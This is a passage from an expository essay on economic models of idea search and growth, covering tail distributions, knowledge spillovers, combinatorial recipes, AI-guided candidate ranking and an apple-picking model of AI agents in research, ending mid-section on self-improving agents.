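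The maximum of log-Pareto draws doesn't converge to any of the three extreme value distributions, even after subtracting and dividing by constants that depend on K. Those operations can correct for a maximum that shifts or stretches as K grows, but here the spread of its logarithm stretches, so we have to take logs first. Jones's theorem avoids the problem by applying the tail function S to the maximum, since S already contains whatever transformation the distribution requires.

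Statisticians already had a theory for such cases, although it is less familiar. Praveena and Ravi (2015), in *Distance between exact and approximate distributions of partial maxima under power normalization*, study maxima rescaled by division and by raising to a power. This rescaling has six families of limits, and log-Pareto draws belong to one of them. With α = 1, the right power after K draws is 1/K. After 100 draws, for example, we take the hundredth root of the best draw, which amounts to the average growth factor per draw. The distribution of this root settles down quickly as K grows. For exact log-Pareto draws, the paper's bound on the approximation error shrinks at least in proportion to 1/K.

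### Why the log-Pareto economy is unrealistic

Jones presents the foundation as an illustration of the theorem and doesn't think it describes real growth. One reason is that it implies far more inequality in firm size than we observe, because with log-Pareto draws the log of productivity has the thick-tailed Fréchet distribution that productivity itself has in Kortum's model.

In a Pareto economy with θ = 3, a product at the 90th percentile of quality is always 2.8 times as good as one at the 10th percentile. In the log-Pareto economy with typical growth of 2%, that ratio is about 74 million after a century.

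Jones also objects that the spread would widen over time. If α is above 2, log productivity has a finite variance, which rises as draws accumulate. At α = 1, neither the mean nor the variance exists, but the percentiles still move apart. After a second century, the ratio of 74 million would be squared.

The missing mean causes a deeper problem for an economy with many products. Kortum's 1994 productivity index is the average of log quality over a continuum of products. At α = 1 or below, that average is infinite from the beginning, so the economy has no growth rate to speak of. One might hope for some slightly thinner tail that keeps the index finite and still delivers steady growth, but there isn't one. Pick any level M. The log of the best draw can't exceed M by more than all the individual excesses over M added together, so

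average of ln A ≤ M + K · e(M)

where e(M) is the average amount by which the log of a single draw exceeds M, counting zero for draws that fall short. If the average log quality of a draw is finite, e(M) becomes as small as we like when M is high enough. Average ln A must then grow more slowly than K. Under constant effort, K is proportional to time, so growth averaged over the whole period since the search began tends to zero.

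This argument goes beyond Jones's paper and recovers much of Kortum's finding that constant effort cannot sustain exponential growth. With constant effort, a fixed distribution and a continuum of independent products, the index either is immediately infinite or has a long-run growth rate of zero.

The result doesn't depend much on which index we use. Eaton and Kortum let buyers substitute between goods with an elasticity σ, and with Pareto draws they need σ to be below θ + 1. At higher values, buyers concentrate so heavily on the few best goods that the average diverges. A log-Pareto tail is thicker than any Pareto tail, so the average diverges for every σ above 1. When σ is above 1 and the average is finite, the index can rise no faster than K to the power 1/(σ − 1), and growth under constant effort tends to zero. If σ is below 1, the goods are complements, and the index stays finite even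 with log-Pareto draws. But the products with the worst draws then hold the economy back, and long-run growth again tends to zero.

The remaining case is an economy whose progress depends on one or a few lines of search, so there is no averaging over a continuum. The log-Pareto frontier is then finite, and growth can be steady or rising, but it comes as long stretches of stagnation broken by enormous leaps. I would not base a forecast of acceleration on this case, and Jones's evidence on firms counts against it.

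### Thick and thin depend on the units

We can use the distribution of a quality measure to choose the right row of the table only if the measure is in the same units as A.

If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, its log has an exponential tail, as the derivation of the Pareto tail showed. So the same ideas have a thin tail when productivity is measured in logs and a thick tail when it is measured in levels.

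Their growth rates also differ. Suppose A grows by 1.2% a year. Its log then rises by 0.012 every year, which is 1.2% of the log when the log is 1 but only 0.12% when it is 10. The log's growth rate therefore falls over time, as the exponential row implies, while the economy keeps growing at a steady rate.

Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar's 2020 model of production networks assumes that log productivity has a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential. As Jones points out, this is the same as assuming that productivity itself is Fréchet, with a Pareto tail. Costs can wrongly suggest that the search is bounded and must soon run out. Unit cost is the price of inputs divided by efficiency, so Eaton and Kortum's Fréchet distribution for the best efficiency becomes a Weibull distribution for the lowest cost, with a floor at zero. But a cost that halves every 50 years never reaches the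 floor, and the productivity it implies doubles every 50 years without limit.

No statistical test can identify the right unit, because records occur equally often in every unit. A technique that beats the best so far does so whether we record its quality, the log of its quality or its cost. We have to choose the unit on economic grounds. In the growth equations, A is productivity, so the unit must be one in which doubling A doubles the output from given inputs.

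Even when a measure has a Pareto tail, its exponent may need converting to give θ for productivity. If output is proportional to the square of some engineering quality, a tail exponent of 6 for that quality becomes a θ of 3. Production chains also lower the effective exponent. In Eaton and Kortum's model, firms use each other's goods as inputs, so a better technique lowers costs at several stages. The real wage then rises with the stock of ideas to the power 1/(θ × labour's share of costs). With θ = 3 and a labour share of one half, the effective exponent is 1.5, and doubling the real wage takes 2.8 times as many ideas instead of 8 times.

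## Letting discoveries enlarge or improve the pool of ideas

Few people believe that the search distribution stays fixed as researchers learn more, and economists have relaxed this assumption in several ways. Past research can improve every new draw, people can copy better techniques from each other, and discoveries can become ingredients of further discoveries. All of these raise φ, by an amount that depends mainly on the spillover exponent γ.

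### Spillovers that shift the distribution

Kortum saw one difficulty in adding spillovers to the 1994 model: it would still have to reproduce flat patenting and steady growth. The spillovers that Kortum added in 1997 take a form that allows both. Adhami (2025) restates it in *Quantifying Knowledge Spillovers Using Firm and Product Dynamics*. In the symbols used here, the chance that a new draw exceeds x is

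S(x) = D^s · x^(−θ)

where D is the number of ideas tried so far and s is the *spillover elasticity*. With s = 0 the distribution is fixed. With s = 1, doubling the number of past ideas doubles the chance that the next one clears any given high bar. The formula applies above the lowest possible quality, D^(s/θ), which rises too.

Since D^s multiplies the whole upper tail, one draw from the improved distribution is worth D^s draws from the original one. K therefore has to count *effective draws*, the number of draws from the original distribution that would have produced the same frontier. Research adds to them at the rate R · D^s. Summing over all past ideas makes K proportional to D^(1+s), and writing D in terms of K gives

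dK/dt ∝ R · K^γ, with γ = s/(1 + s)

The frontier is still proportional to K^(1/θ), so it grows at 1/θ times the growth rate of K. That is proportional to R · K^(γ−1), or R · A^(−θ(1−γ)). Multiplying by A,

dA/dt ∝ R · A^(1−θ(1−γ))

so φ = 1 − θ(1 − γ) and β = θ(1 − γ). Since θ is positive, φ passes 1 only when γ does. A thicker Pareto tail brings φ closer to 1 but can't take it across.

The table shows the effect for θ = 3. The last column assumes constant research effort.

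| s | γ | φ | Years for growth to fall from 2% to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 167 |
| no finite value | 1 | 1 | never |

However large s is, s/(1 + s) stays below 1, so Kortum's form rules out acceleration under constant effort. With s = 9, the thousandth idea improves the odds of later ones by about 0.9%, and the ten-thousandth by only 0.09%. γ would equal 1 only if every idea improved the odds by the same percentage. Whether knowledge works like that is an empirical question, but using a power function assumes that it doesn't.

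Growth data alone can't answer this question, because they identify only β. With spillovers, the values of 1.8 and 2.8 in Kortum's 1994 calibration are estimates of θ(1 − γ). If γ is between 0.72 and 0.82, θ could be 10, as the statistical studies of research and productivity implied. Spillovers could therefore explain some of the conflict in that calibration, if those studies mostly miss the benefits that one firm's research has for other firms.

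Adhami estimates spillovers from the rate at which firms disappear. If knowledge spills over strongly, each generation of products is much better than the last, so older products lose market share and disappear sooner. Sudden drops in demand also eliminate products, but they affect young firms most, whereas gradual obsolescence raises exit rates at all ages. By fitting the exit rates of US private businesses at ages 1 to 19, Adhami finds that spillovers create a gap of 16 percentage points between the social and private returns to research.

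In that model the gap equals s times the growth rate of the knowledge stock. If the stock grows by 1% a year, s is 16 and γ would be 0.94. If it grows by 3.6%, s is 4.4 and γ would be 0.82. This conversion is rough, because new products in Adhami's model only partly displace old ones. Progress there depends on the average draw, and quality would stop rising without spillovers. The estimate also assumes Kortum's power function, so γ would have come out below 1 whatever the exit data were.

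γ may not be constant either. Kortum cites work by Ricardo Caballero and Adam Jaffe, who used patent citations to estimate that successive generations of patents have produced weaker spillovers. In a 2026 working paper, Ganguli explains how this could happen. Inventors spread out to claim new territory, which makes their inventions more valuable but harder for others to absorb. The calibrated model attributes about 40% of the long-run fall in US research productivity to such changes in distance. If so, β has been rising for a reason unrelated to the tail.

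### Draws scaled to the technique in use

The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* gets φ = 1 by setting X, the lowest possible quality of a new idea, at a fixed fraction χ of A. A draw then beats A with probability χ^θ, whatever A is. With θ = 3 and χ = 1/2, one draw in eight succeeds, and a successful draw improves on A by 50% on average. Each draw therefore adds about 6% on average, and one draw per product every three years is enough for growth of about 2% a year.

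The note's reason for the assumption is that researchers learn from the state of the art and direct their search towards technologies more advanced than any they could have thought of before. This is a good reason to expect X to rise, but it doesn't show that X rises in full proportion to A.

Suppose instead that X rises by κ% when the frontier rises by 1%. The tail is X^θ · x^(−θ), so each draw is worth X^θ original draws. X^θ is proportional to A^(κθ), or K^κ, so γ equals κ. The spillover exponent γ is therefore the percentage by which the worst new idea improves when the best existing technique improves by 1%. At γ = 0.5, making the frontier 100 times better makes the worst new idea only 10 times better.

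The equation dK/dt = R · K^γ eventually fails when γ is above 1. The worst new idea then gains on the frontier and eventually overtakes it. After that, every draw is an improvement, so the success rate can't rise any further. The equation leaves out this limit and lets the implied probability of success exceed 1, which is why it predicts a finite-time blow-up.

The search process does not reproduce the blow-up in the smooth equation that was supposed to summarise it. Once X has passed A, each draw multiplies the log of the frontier, ln A, by roughly γ. With constant research effort, ln A grows exponentially, so the frontier grows double-exponentially but stays finite at every date. Growth therefore still accelerates without any increase in research effort. If γ = 1.1 and each product gets one draw per decade, the growth rate eventually doubles about every 70 years.

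### Learning from ideas already in use

In another group of models, people improve by copying each other. *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014) assumes a constant population in which people differ in productivity and divide their time between producing and searching. A searcher meets another person at random and adopts that person's technique if it is better. Each person's productivity is therefore the best of all they have come across, just as the frontier is the best of all draws.

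Suppose everyone meets others at the same rate a, and let S be the share of people above some productivity level x. Someone below x moves above it by meeting one of the people already there, so

dS/dt = a · S · (1 − S)

This is the equation for the spread of an infection. At high productivity levels S is close to zero, so it grows at rate a. The upper tail therefore grows by a factor of e^(at), as if the number of effective draws were growing at rate a, even though the population is constant. This corresponds to γ = 1, because everyone who learns a technique becomes another source of it.

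The results for research effort rising at a steady rate therefore also hold here, with a in place of n. If productivity starts with a Pareto tail, it grows at a/θ forever. If it starts with a lognormal or thinner tail, growth fades. Lucas and Moll also find that a fatter initial tail raises growth by making people search more. But nobody can spend more than all their time searching, so a has a ceiling, and with a Pareto tail growth can't keep accelerating.

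Copying alone can't sustain growth forever in a finite population. If a million people have productivities with a Pareto tail of θ = 3, the best of them is about 80 times as productive as the median. At 2% growth a year, the median person reaches that level in about 220 years and then has nobody better to learn from. Lucas and Moll avoid this by assuming that the stock of good ideas is inexhaustible. Jesse Perla and Christopher Tonetti, whose similar model appeared in the same journal issue, assume Pareto-distributed knowledge and derive explicit formulas for growth.

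Lucas and Moll show that an outside source of new ideas gives the same long-run distribution of productivity. They also credit Erzo Luttmer with an alternative in which small random changes in each person's productivity keep producing new leaders. An extension of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* gives experts a fixed number of new draws each period from an unbounded distribution, on top of what they inherit. New ideas keep people from running out of ideas to copy, but growth still lasts only if that distribution has a Pareto-like tail, and it vanishes if the tail is thin.

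Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, combine copying with invention. A new idea has quality

z · q^γ

where z is an original component with a Pareto tail and q is the quality of an existing technique that inspired it. (The paper writes β for this exponent.) If γ = 0.5, an inspiration twice as good makes the new idea 41% better on average. When inspirations come at random from the best techniques in the economy, the stock of knowledge obeys the same equation as before, dK/dt ∝ R · K^γ. Kortum's fixed distribution is the special case γ = 0.

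Buera and Oberfield have to assume that γ is below 1 because a constant in the equation grows with γ and becomes infinite at γ = 1. The constant is 1.8 at γ = 0.5, 9.5 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. When γ = 1, the rare, outstanding inspirations carry over in full and inventors improve on them by amounts that have their own Pareto tail, so new ideas have a thicker tail than the ideas that inspired them. Pure copying avoids this because a copy is never better than the original. The restriction keeps the model finite and isn't a finding about how inventors learn.

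Some evidence favours an intermediate value of γ. Buera and Oberfield let producers learn from the foreign firms that sell in their country and compare the model with productivity between 1962 and 2000. In their preferred calibration, changes in trade explain more than twice as much of the variation in productivity growth as they do without learning, and the model explains over a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan. Trade explains the most when γ is well away from both 0 and 1. This evidence is about how countries catch up, which is easier to observe than progress at the world frontier, where γ matters for acceleration.

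### Combining existing ideas

In the models discussed so far, past ideas improve the quality of new draws. They can also increase the number of things to try, because a new idea is often a combination of old ones. As Jones recounts, Paul Romer pointed out that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can form more combinations than there are atoms in the universe.

Even if ideas combine only in pairs, a hundred ideas make 4,950 combinations, and two hundred make 19,900. If a fixed share of all pairs turned into new ideas each year, yearly additions would be roughly proportional to the square of the number of existing ideas, and the total would reach infinity at a finite date.

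Martin Weitzman built a growth model on such combinations in 1998 and found that their supply soon stops mattering, because working out which ones are any good takes resources. While there are few combinations, more of them means more discoveries. Once there are more than the economy can process, growth depends on how many it can process, and adding more combinations has practically no effect. Whether growth accelerates then depends mainly on research effort and how fast that effort can grow.

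Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) also put combinations into the idea production function. According to Jones, they prevent explosive growth by assuming that the elasticity of new ideas with respect to combinations falls to zero. Because they chose this assumption to rule out acceleration, their model isn't evidence on whether combining ideas leads to it.

### Jones's recipes

Jones keeps the idea that processing takes effort but makes processing far more productive. Researchers work through ingredients one at a time. After they have dealt with N of them, they know the quality of every recipe that those ingredients can form. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so there are

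K = 2^N

recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the total. The quality of each recipe is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best.

New ideas can serve as ingredients for later ones, so the distribution doesn't need to shift as knowledge advances. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, but in this model the quality of the smartphone recipe was always the same.

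By Jones's theorem, the chance of beating the frontier is about 1/K, which is now 2^(−N). With an exponential tail, the typical frontier is ln K, or 0.69N, so it is proportional to the number of ingredients, N. If N grows by 2% a year, so does the frontier. With the same tail but ordinary exponential growth in the number of draws, the frontier's growth rate faded to zero.

Suppose researchers have processed 20 ingredients and N grows by 2% a year. N reaches 40 after 35 years and 80 after 69. The number of recipes rises from about a million to a trillion and then to 10^24. The table shows the typical frontier and, in brackets, its growth rate at that moment.

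| Search distribution | N = 20 | N = 40 | N = 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4.8 (1.18%) | 7.0 (1.10%) | 10.2 (1.05%) |
| Exponential | 13.9 (2%) | 27.7 (2%) | 55.5 (2%) |
| Lognormal | 117 (5.6%) | 1,150 (7.7%) | 27,400 (10.8%) |
| Pareto, θ = 3 | 102 (9.2%) | 10,300 (18.5%) | 107 million (37%) |

With normal draws, growth settles at half the growth rate of N. With lognormal draws, the growth rate rises with the square root of N, so it doubles every 69 years. With Pareto draws, the growth rate rises in proportion to N and doubles every 35 years. Growth is double-exponential in both the lognormal and Pareto cases. The Pareto tail that Kortum needed for steady growth is thick enough here to make growth accelerate.

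Jones proves that growth is steady here exactly when the distribution's tail elasticity η(x) eventually rises as a power of x. The normal, exponential, Weibull and gamma distributions all meet this condition. The Gompertz distribution's tail is too thin, so its frontier rises by only a constant absolute amount per year. Steady growth still needs a particular kind of tail, as it did in Kortum's model, but many of the distributions that statisticians use most have it.

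We therefore can't infer the shape of the tail from past growth without knowing how fast the number of draws has grown. If researchers work through every combination, a century of roughly steady growth is strong evidence against a Pareto tail and even against a lognormal one. If they don't, the same growth is evidence against thin tails.

### How combinations change φ

In the table, N grows at a steady rate because Jones assumes a growing number of researchers. Ingredients have their own production function,

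dN/dt = δ · R^λ · N^ψ

where ψ is the effect of ingredients already processed on the processing of new ones. (Jones writes it as φ.) Jones assumes that ψ is below 1. What this implies for the frontier itself depends on the tail.

For an exponential tail, A is proportional to N, so the two production functions have the same exponent and φ = ψ. For a normal tail, A is proportional to the square root of N, which gives φ = 1 − 2(1 − ψ). In general, if the tail falls like exp(−x^k),

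φ = 1 − k(1 − ψ)

This has the same form as φ = 1 − θ(1 − γ), with k in place of θ and ψ in place of γ. Combinations with thin tails therefore also give semi-endogenous growth. Growth can be steady without a Pareto tail, but φ is still below 1, so growth fades if research effort is constant.

With a Pareto tail, by contrast, ln A is proportional to N. If ψ = 0 and research effort is constant, researchers add the same number of ingredients each year, and the frontier grows exponentially. This matches Romer's result without requiring a log-Pareto distribution, which implies implausibly large leaps. If ψ is above zero, growth accelerates. At ψ = 0.5, for example, N rises with the square of time, so the growth rate rises in proportion to time.

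With a lognormal tail, the threshold is ψ = 0.5, and growth accelerates under constant effort when ψ is above it. Jones doesn't discuss constant effort for these tails, but the results follow from substituting the path of N into the formula for the frontier. None of these cases involves a blow-up, because N stays finite at every date if ψ is at most 1.

So searching over combinations is compatible with strong feedback. A fairly ordinary tail in the distribution of recipe quality and a modest benefit from past ingredients are enough for growth to accelerate without more researchers. This result depends on the assumption that one more ingredient lets researchers learn the quality of twice as many recipes.

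### Can anyone evaluate 2^N recipes?

Researchers can't test every recipe that a new ingredient makes possible. Adding one ingredient to a pool of 80 creates about 1.2 × 10^24 new recipes, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

One of Jones's replies is that bad ideas take no time to reject. When Romer presented the combinatorial argument, George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream, which nobody needs to make in order to reject. Chess grandmasters likewise find strong moves while examining few of the enormous number of possible lines. Only the recipes that beat the current best take much time, and there are few of those. Doubling the number of draws yields 0.69 new records on average, whether the total starts at a thousand or at 10^24. If a researcher processes a constant number of ingredients per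 year, the number of promising recipes to work on each year is constant too.

This reply is right about the number of successes, but it assumes that researchers can recognise them. If a filter effortlessly rejected 999,999 recipes in every million, about 10^18 would still be left to examine at N = 80, and that number would double with each added ingredient. To keep it constant, the filter would have to become twice as selective each time N rose by one. Researchers' judgement would therefore have to improve as fast as the number of combinations grows, which is a much stronger assumption than that they can easily dismiss bad combinations such as chicken ice cream.

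Jones also argues that the model fits the data, because it predicts an exponential rise in the flow of valuable ideas, and patents and publications have risen that way. This fit supports thin tails and small improvements. It is weaker evidence that anyone evaluates 2^N recipes, because other processes can also produce a rising flow of small improvements.

Jones's remaining reply is a partial concession. Research teams and the number of technologies combined in each patent have both grown, so evaluating the best recipes may take ever larger teams. In the model, ψ would then be negative. A growing research force could still sustain steady growth, but constant research effort could not produce accelerating growth with either a Pareto or a lognormal tail.

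If each researcher can evaluate only a fixed number of recipes, Weitzman's limit applies again. Cumulative draws then grow only with research effort, and combining ideas just keeps researchers from running out of recipes to try.

There is also a middle case. Suppose recipes can contain at most m ingredients. For large N, the number of recipes is then roughly proportional to N^m instead of 2^N. Eighty ingredients make 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples, which is a manageable number. If researchers add ingredients at the rate R, then

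dK/dt ∝ R · K^(1−1/m)

so γ is 1/2 for pairs and 2/3 for triples. Only when recipes can be of any length does γ reach 1. In the full set of recipes from 80 ingredients, the average one uses 40. Combination therefore gives the very strong feedback of Jones's model only if useful ideas keep getting more complicated as knowledge grows.

### Recipes that share ingredients

The other main objection is that similar recipes should have similar quality, so changing one ingredient out of eighty hardly gives an independent draw. Jones expects the result to hold if the correlation fades quickly, because blocks of similar draws then behave like independent draws.

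The objection matters less than it seems to when tails are thin. Suppose correlation reduces the number of effectively independent recipes from 2^N to 2^(N/2). At N = 80, this leaves only one in a trillion. But with an exponential tail, the frontier depends on the log of the number of draws, so it is half as high at every date and grows at the same rate. The same reasoning weakens the objection about evaluation, because researchers could overlook nearly all recipes as long as the number they assess keeps multiplying with each ingredient.

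Correlation can even make the search easier. In the extreme case, a recipe's quality is the sum of its ingredients' contributions. The best recipe then includes every ingredient that helps, and finding it takes N tests instead of 2^N. The frontier is again roughly proportional to N. If the contributions multiply instead, so that each useful ingredient raises quality by some percentage, ln A is proportional to N, and growth accelerates whenever ingredients arrive at an increasing rate. We therefore need to know how ingredients interact, which the assumption of independent draws leaves out.

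### How much invention is recombination?

Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas (2013), as cited by Jones, found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. More than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents, so old ingredients evidently stay useful, as the recipe model requires. But patent classes are broad, and a new combination of them doesn't show how many other combinations the inventor considered.

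Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, uses a finer measure based on a small-molecule drug's functional groups, the standard chemical units that govern its properties. Teng counts a drug as novel if it contains a group found in no earlier drug in the data, and as a recombination if it combines known groups for the first time.

Among new anti-allergic drugs between 1990 and 2010, 79% were recombinations and 13% were novel. In 35% of new drugs, firms recombined only groups they had already used, and in 44% they brought in at least one group that another firm had pioneered. Recombination became more common over time and novelty rarer. Novel drugs were worth more, however. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, the novel ones drew a stronger stock market response and more citations from later patents.

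Teng fits these data with a growth model in which firms look for new ingredients and recombine old ones. As the pool of known ingredients expands, an ingredient that is new to one firm is more likely to have been found already by another. Removing recombination from the model cuts growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. Subsidies for finding new ingredients raise growth substantially but temporarily, whereas subsidies for recombination raise it permanently. The model covers only one class of drugs, and its long-run results depend heavily on the assumption that new ingredients become ever harder to find.

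The same data are less encouraging in Jones's model, where the best idea drawn from a thin-tailed distribution can improve steadily only if the number of ingredients grows steadily. Teng's figures suggest that new ingredients are becoming scarcer. In Teng's model, abundant recombination makes up for this scarcity. We can't tell which model is right from counts of new molecules, because that depends on how much better each new combination is than existing drugs.

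## Replacing random draws with guided search

In the models so far, researchers can't tell a good idea from a bad one until they have tried it. The Barbados breeders had to grow a seedling to learn its yield. If they could have predicted yields from the parent plants, they would have needed fewer seedlings for each new variety. How much prediction can help depends on how much researchers can learn about untried ideas from the ones they have already tried.

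### Three kinds of landscape

A map can represent each possible technique as a location and its quality as the height of the ground. Researchers know the height only at the locations they have tested. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* sorts such maps into random, rugged and regular landscapes.

On a random landscape every height is an independent draw, as in Kortum's 1994 model. Past tests don't help predict the height at a new location, so progress depends on the number of tests, and the only useful skill is remembering where one has already looked. Cunningham's examples include finding planets and viruses, mapping a genome, and breeding plants by replanting the best of the last crop. Breeding is a doubtful example, since yields at the Barbados station had some structure to exploit. The station needed far fewer seedlings per success once it chose crosses for particular traits.

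On a rugged landscape, nearby locations have similar heights. Callander (2011), in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, models this with *Brownian motion*, a random path on which the change in height between two places has a variance proportional to the distance between them and is independent of changes elsewhere. People see their predecessors' attempts and results, but only the nearest tested points on either side of an untested point help predict its height. If their heights are 10 and 14, the best guess for the point halfway between them is 12, and thinking harder cannot improve it. Researchers need fewer tests than on a random landscape, but once they interpolate correctly, they can speed up only by running more tests.

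In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) model the answers to scientific questions as the same kind of path. Between two known answers a distance X apart, the variance of the best guess at distance d from one of them is d(X − d)/X, which peaks at X/4 in the middle. At distance d beyond the last known answer, the variance is d. Researchers search a range of possible answers around the best guess, and the cost of a given chance of success is proportional to the variance, so a question twice as far beyond the last known answer costs twice as much to answer with the same chance of success.

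In this model a discovery is valuable because it lets people make better guesses about neighbouring questions. They act on a guess only if its variance is below some tolerance T. Summed over all questions, the benefit of a discovery at distance d beyond the frontier is d − d²/(6T), for d up to 4T. This is greatest at d = 3T, because people can already guess fairly well about closer questions and can't guess reliably across a wider gap. Carnehl and Schneider find that a patient funder may want to pay for more distant discoveries, because these guide later researchers who fill the gap. Past discoveries therefore make later ones easier, but the model has no best technique, so it doesn't give a value for φ.

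A regular landscape has an underlying structure, so every past test can inform a guess about every untried location. With the additive recipes in the previous section, for example, someone who knows that the ingredients' contributions add up needs only one test per ingredient, while someone who doesn't know this may as well draw recipes at random. Better prediction does replace tests on these landscapes, and Cunningham expects AI to have its largest effects there.

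It isn't always clear which kind of landscape a field has. Cunningham treats protein folding as regular, while Carnehl and Schneider use it to illustrate the rugged case, since proteins with similar amino-acid sequences tend to have similar structures. The success of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts structures from sequences, favours Cunningham's view, because on a Brownian landscape it could have learned nothing beyond simple interpolation.

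*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans 2025) adds AI to Carnehl and Schneider's model by assuming that the AI answers questions perfectly within some range of what is known. No predictor could do that on a true Brownian path, so the assumption adds structure. Scientists in the model ignore the AI if its range is short. If the range is moderate, they choose less novel questions than before so that the AI can fill the gap between the new answer and existing knowledge. They choose more novel questions only if the range is long. Better prediction can therefore make research less novel for a while, though Gans considers this an efficient adaptation.

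### Ranking candidates before testing

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models an innovator, such as a firm looking for a drug, that uses predictions to choose what to test. The innovator has a huge set of candidates and a predictor that gives each one a probability of success. It tests them from most to least likely and stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's probability times the prize is less than the cost of a test.

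Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of which ten work on average, and a test costs 2% of the prize. Without a predictor, each candidate has a 1% chance of working, so no test is worth running. The table shows what happens when a predictor picks a shortlist of 20. The remaining candidates all have chances below 2%, so the innovator never tests them.

| Chance for each shortlisted candidate | Chance of a discovery | Average number of tests | Expected profit (share of prize) |
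| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shortlist | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 64% | 12.8 | 38% |
| 20% | 99% | 4.9 | 89% |

A better predictor usually brings more discoveries with fewer tests, but not always. Suppose a refinement of the 5% predictor shows that two of the 20 each have a 35% chance and the others each have less than 2%. The innovator now tests only those two. Profit rises to 54% of the prize, but the chance of a discovery falls to 58%, because the innovator gives up sooner.

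The same logic shows what guidance does to the number of draws, a step that goes beyond the paper. Suppose researchers can score M candidates by computer for every one they test. If the scores are perfect, testing the top candidate is worth M random draws, so

dK/dt = R · M

where R is now the number of tests per year. If M is constant, guidance multiplies the draws but leaves φ unchanged. If M doubles every two years because computing gets cheaper, K eventually grows at about 35% a year with a constant number of tests. With a Pareto tail of θ = 3, the frontier then grows at about 12% a year. That is very fast, but it is steady. Acceleration would require M to grow faster than exponentially.

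Imperfect scores help much less. Suppose scores and log quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates then has the same expected log quality as the best of about 12 random draws, and the best-scoring of a million matches the best of about 80. For large M, testing the best-scoring of M candidates is equivalent to making roughly M to the power of the squared correlation random draws.

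Tests also produce data that can improve the scores. Agrawal and colleagues note that an innovator may test unpromising candidates in poorly explored regions to get such data. In the previous section's terms, this is a spillover from past draws to new ones. But the correlation can't rise above 1, so once prediction is nearly perfect, further gains have to come from more candidates or more tests.

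Slow tests also limit these gains. With the 20% shortlist, a firm that tests one drug at a time needs about five tests on average, but if each test takes two years, it may prefer to run many at once and pay for some it turns out not to need. Faster tests let it learn from each result before choosing the next candidate. Agrawal and colleagues therefore treat prediction and testing capacity as complements, and warn that better predictions may achieve little without investment in laboratories.

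In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) extend the argument to four stages of research, from choosing a question to testing a design, and multiply the productivities of the stages together. This understates the testing bottleneck, because it implies that making prediction ten times better always yields ten times the output. In the ranking model, no predictor can achieve more than one success per test, so if one test in five already succeeds, perfect prediction can raise successes per test only fivefold.

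### A model in which agents take the easy ideas

Ranking leads researchers to try the most promising ideas first, so the ideas that remain are harder. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, ask what follows when AI agents search quickly but can find only the easier ideas. Both work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They compare unfound improvements to apples on a tree that a person can pick all the way to the top, while a robot reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples still on the tree is

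remaining = L · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − L) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

L is the share within the agents' reach (Cunningham and Shetty write λ). x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find unpicked apples per unit of spending. Humans and agents both deplete the low branches, but only humans deplete the high ones.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1. The table shows the share picked at different budgets.

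| Budget | Agents only | Humans only | Best mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

The agents start fast, but humans overtake them at a budget of about 5.1. The best plan is to use agents until the next dollar finds as much when spent on humans, which happens at

x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[ L(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − L) r_H) ]

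or 1.79 here. By then the agents have picked a third of the apples, which would have cost 4.05 with humans alone. All later spending goes to humans, who remove the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without agents. The agents have saved 2.26 units of spending once, and have not changed the pace of what follows. Running them again with another 1.79 would find only 5.6% of the apples instead of a third.

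Most models of AI in research predict a lasting speed-up, because in them AI either multiplies the productivity of human researchers or acts as more researchers of the same kind. In the apple-picking model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to the human pace until a generation with greater reach arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to be smoother, since new AI models come out often and human discoveries open up new work for agents. Their model leaves out humans working with AI assistance.

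### Why one number is no longer enough

The idea production function describes the state of knowledge with a single number, A. Suppose one project has used agents and another has used humans, and each has found a third of the available improvements. On the numbers above, the apples left on the low branches make up 7% of all apples in the first project and 27% in the second. One more unit of spending on agents would find about 4% of all apples in the first project and 17% in the second. Agents would therefore make progress about four times as fast in the second project, even though A is the same in both.

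When agents and humans find different ideas, a model has to track which ideas remain within the agents' reach and which remain beyond it. A random search model doesn't need to do this, because a draw's chance of success depends only on the height of the frontier.

Cunningham and Shetty link the two approaches by setting

A = [−ln(remaining)]^(1/β)

With humans alone, A is then proportional to cumulative effort to the power 1/β, as in the standard model. With agents alone, −ln(remaining) can't exceed −ln(0.6), or 0.51, so A has a ceiling however much effort they put in. We therefore can't predict the returns to agents' research from an estimate of β based on decades of human research, or from a brief burst of progress by agents.

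### When improvement sustains itself

The ceiling moves if the apples make the robot taller. In a dynamic version of the model, agents work on AI research, and each generation picks everything within its reach. The reach of the next generation rises by b for each unit of apples picked, once the total has passed a minimum. (Cunningham and Shetty write β for b, but it has nothing to do with the β above.)

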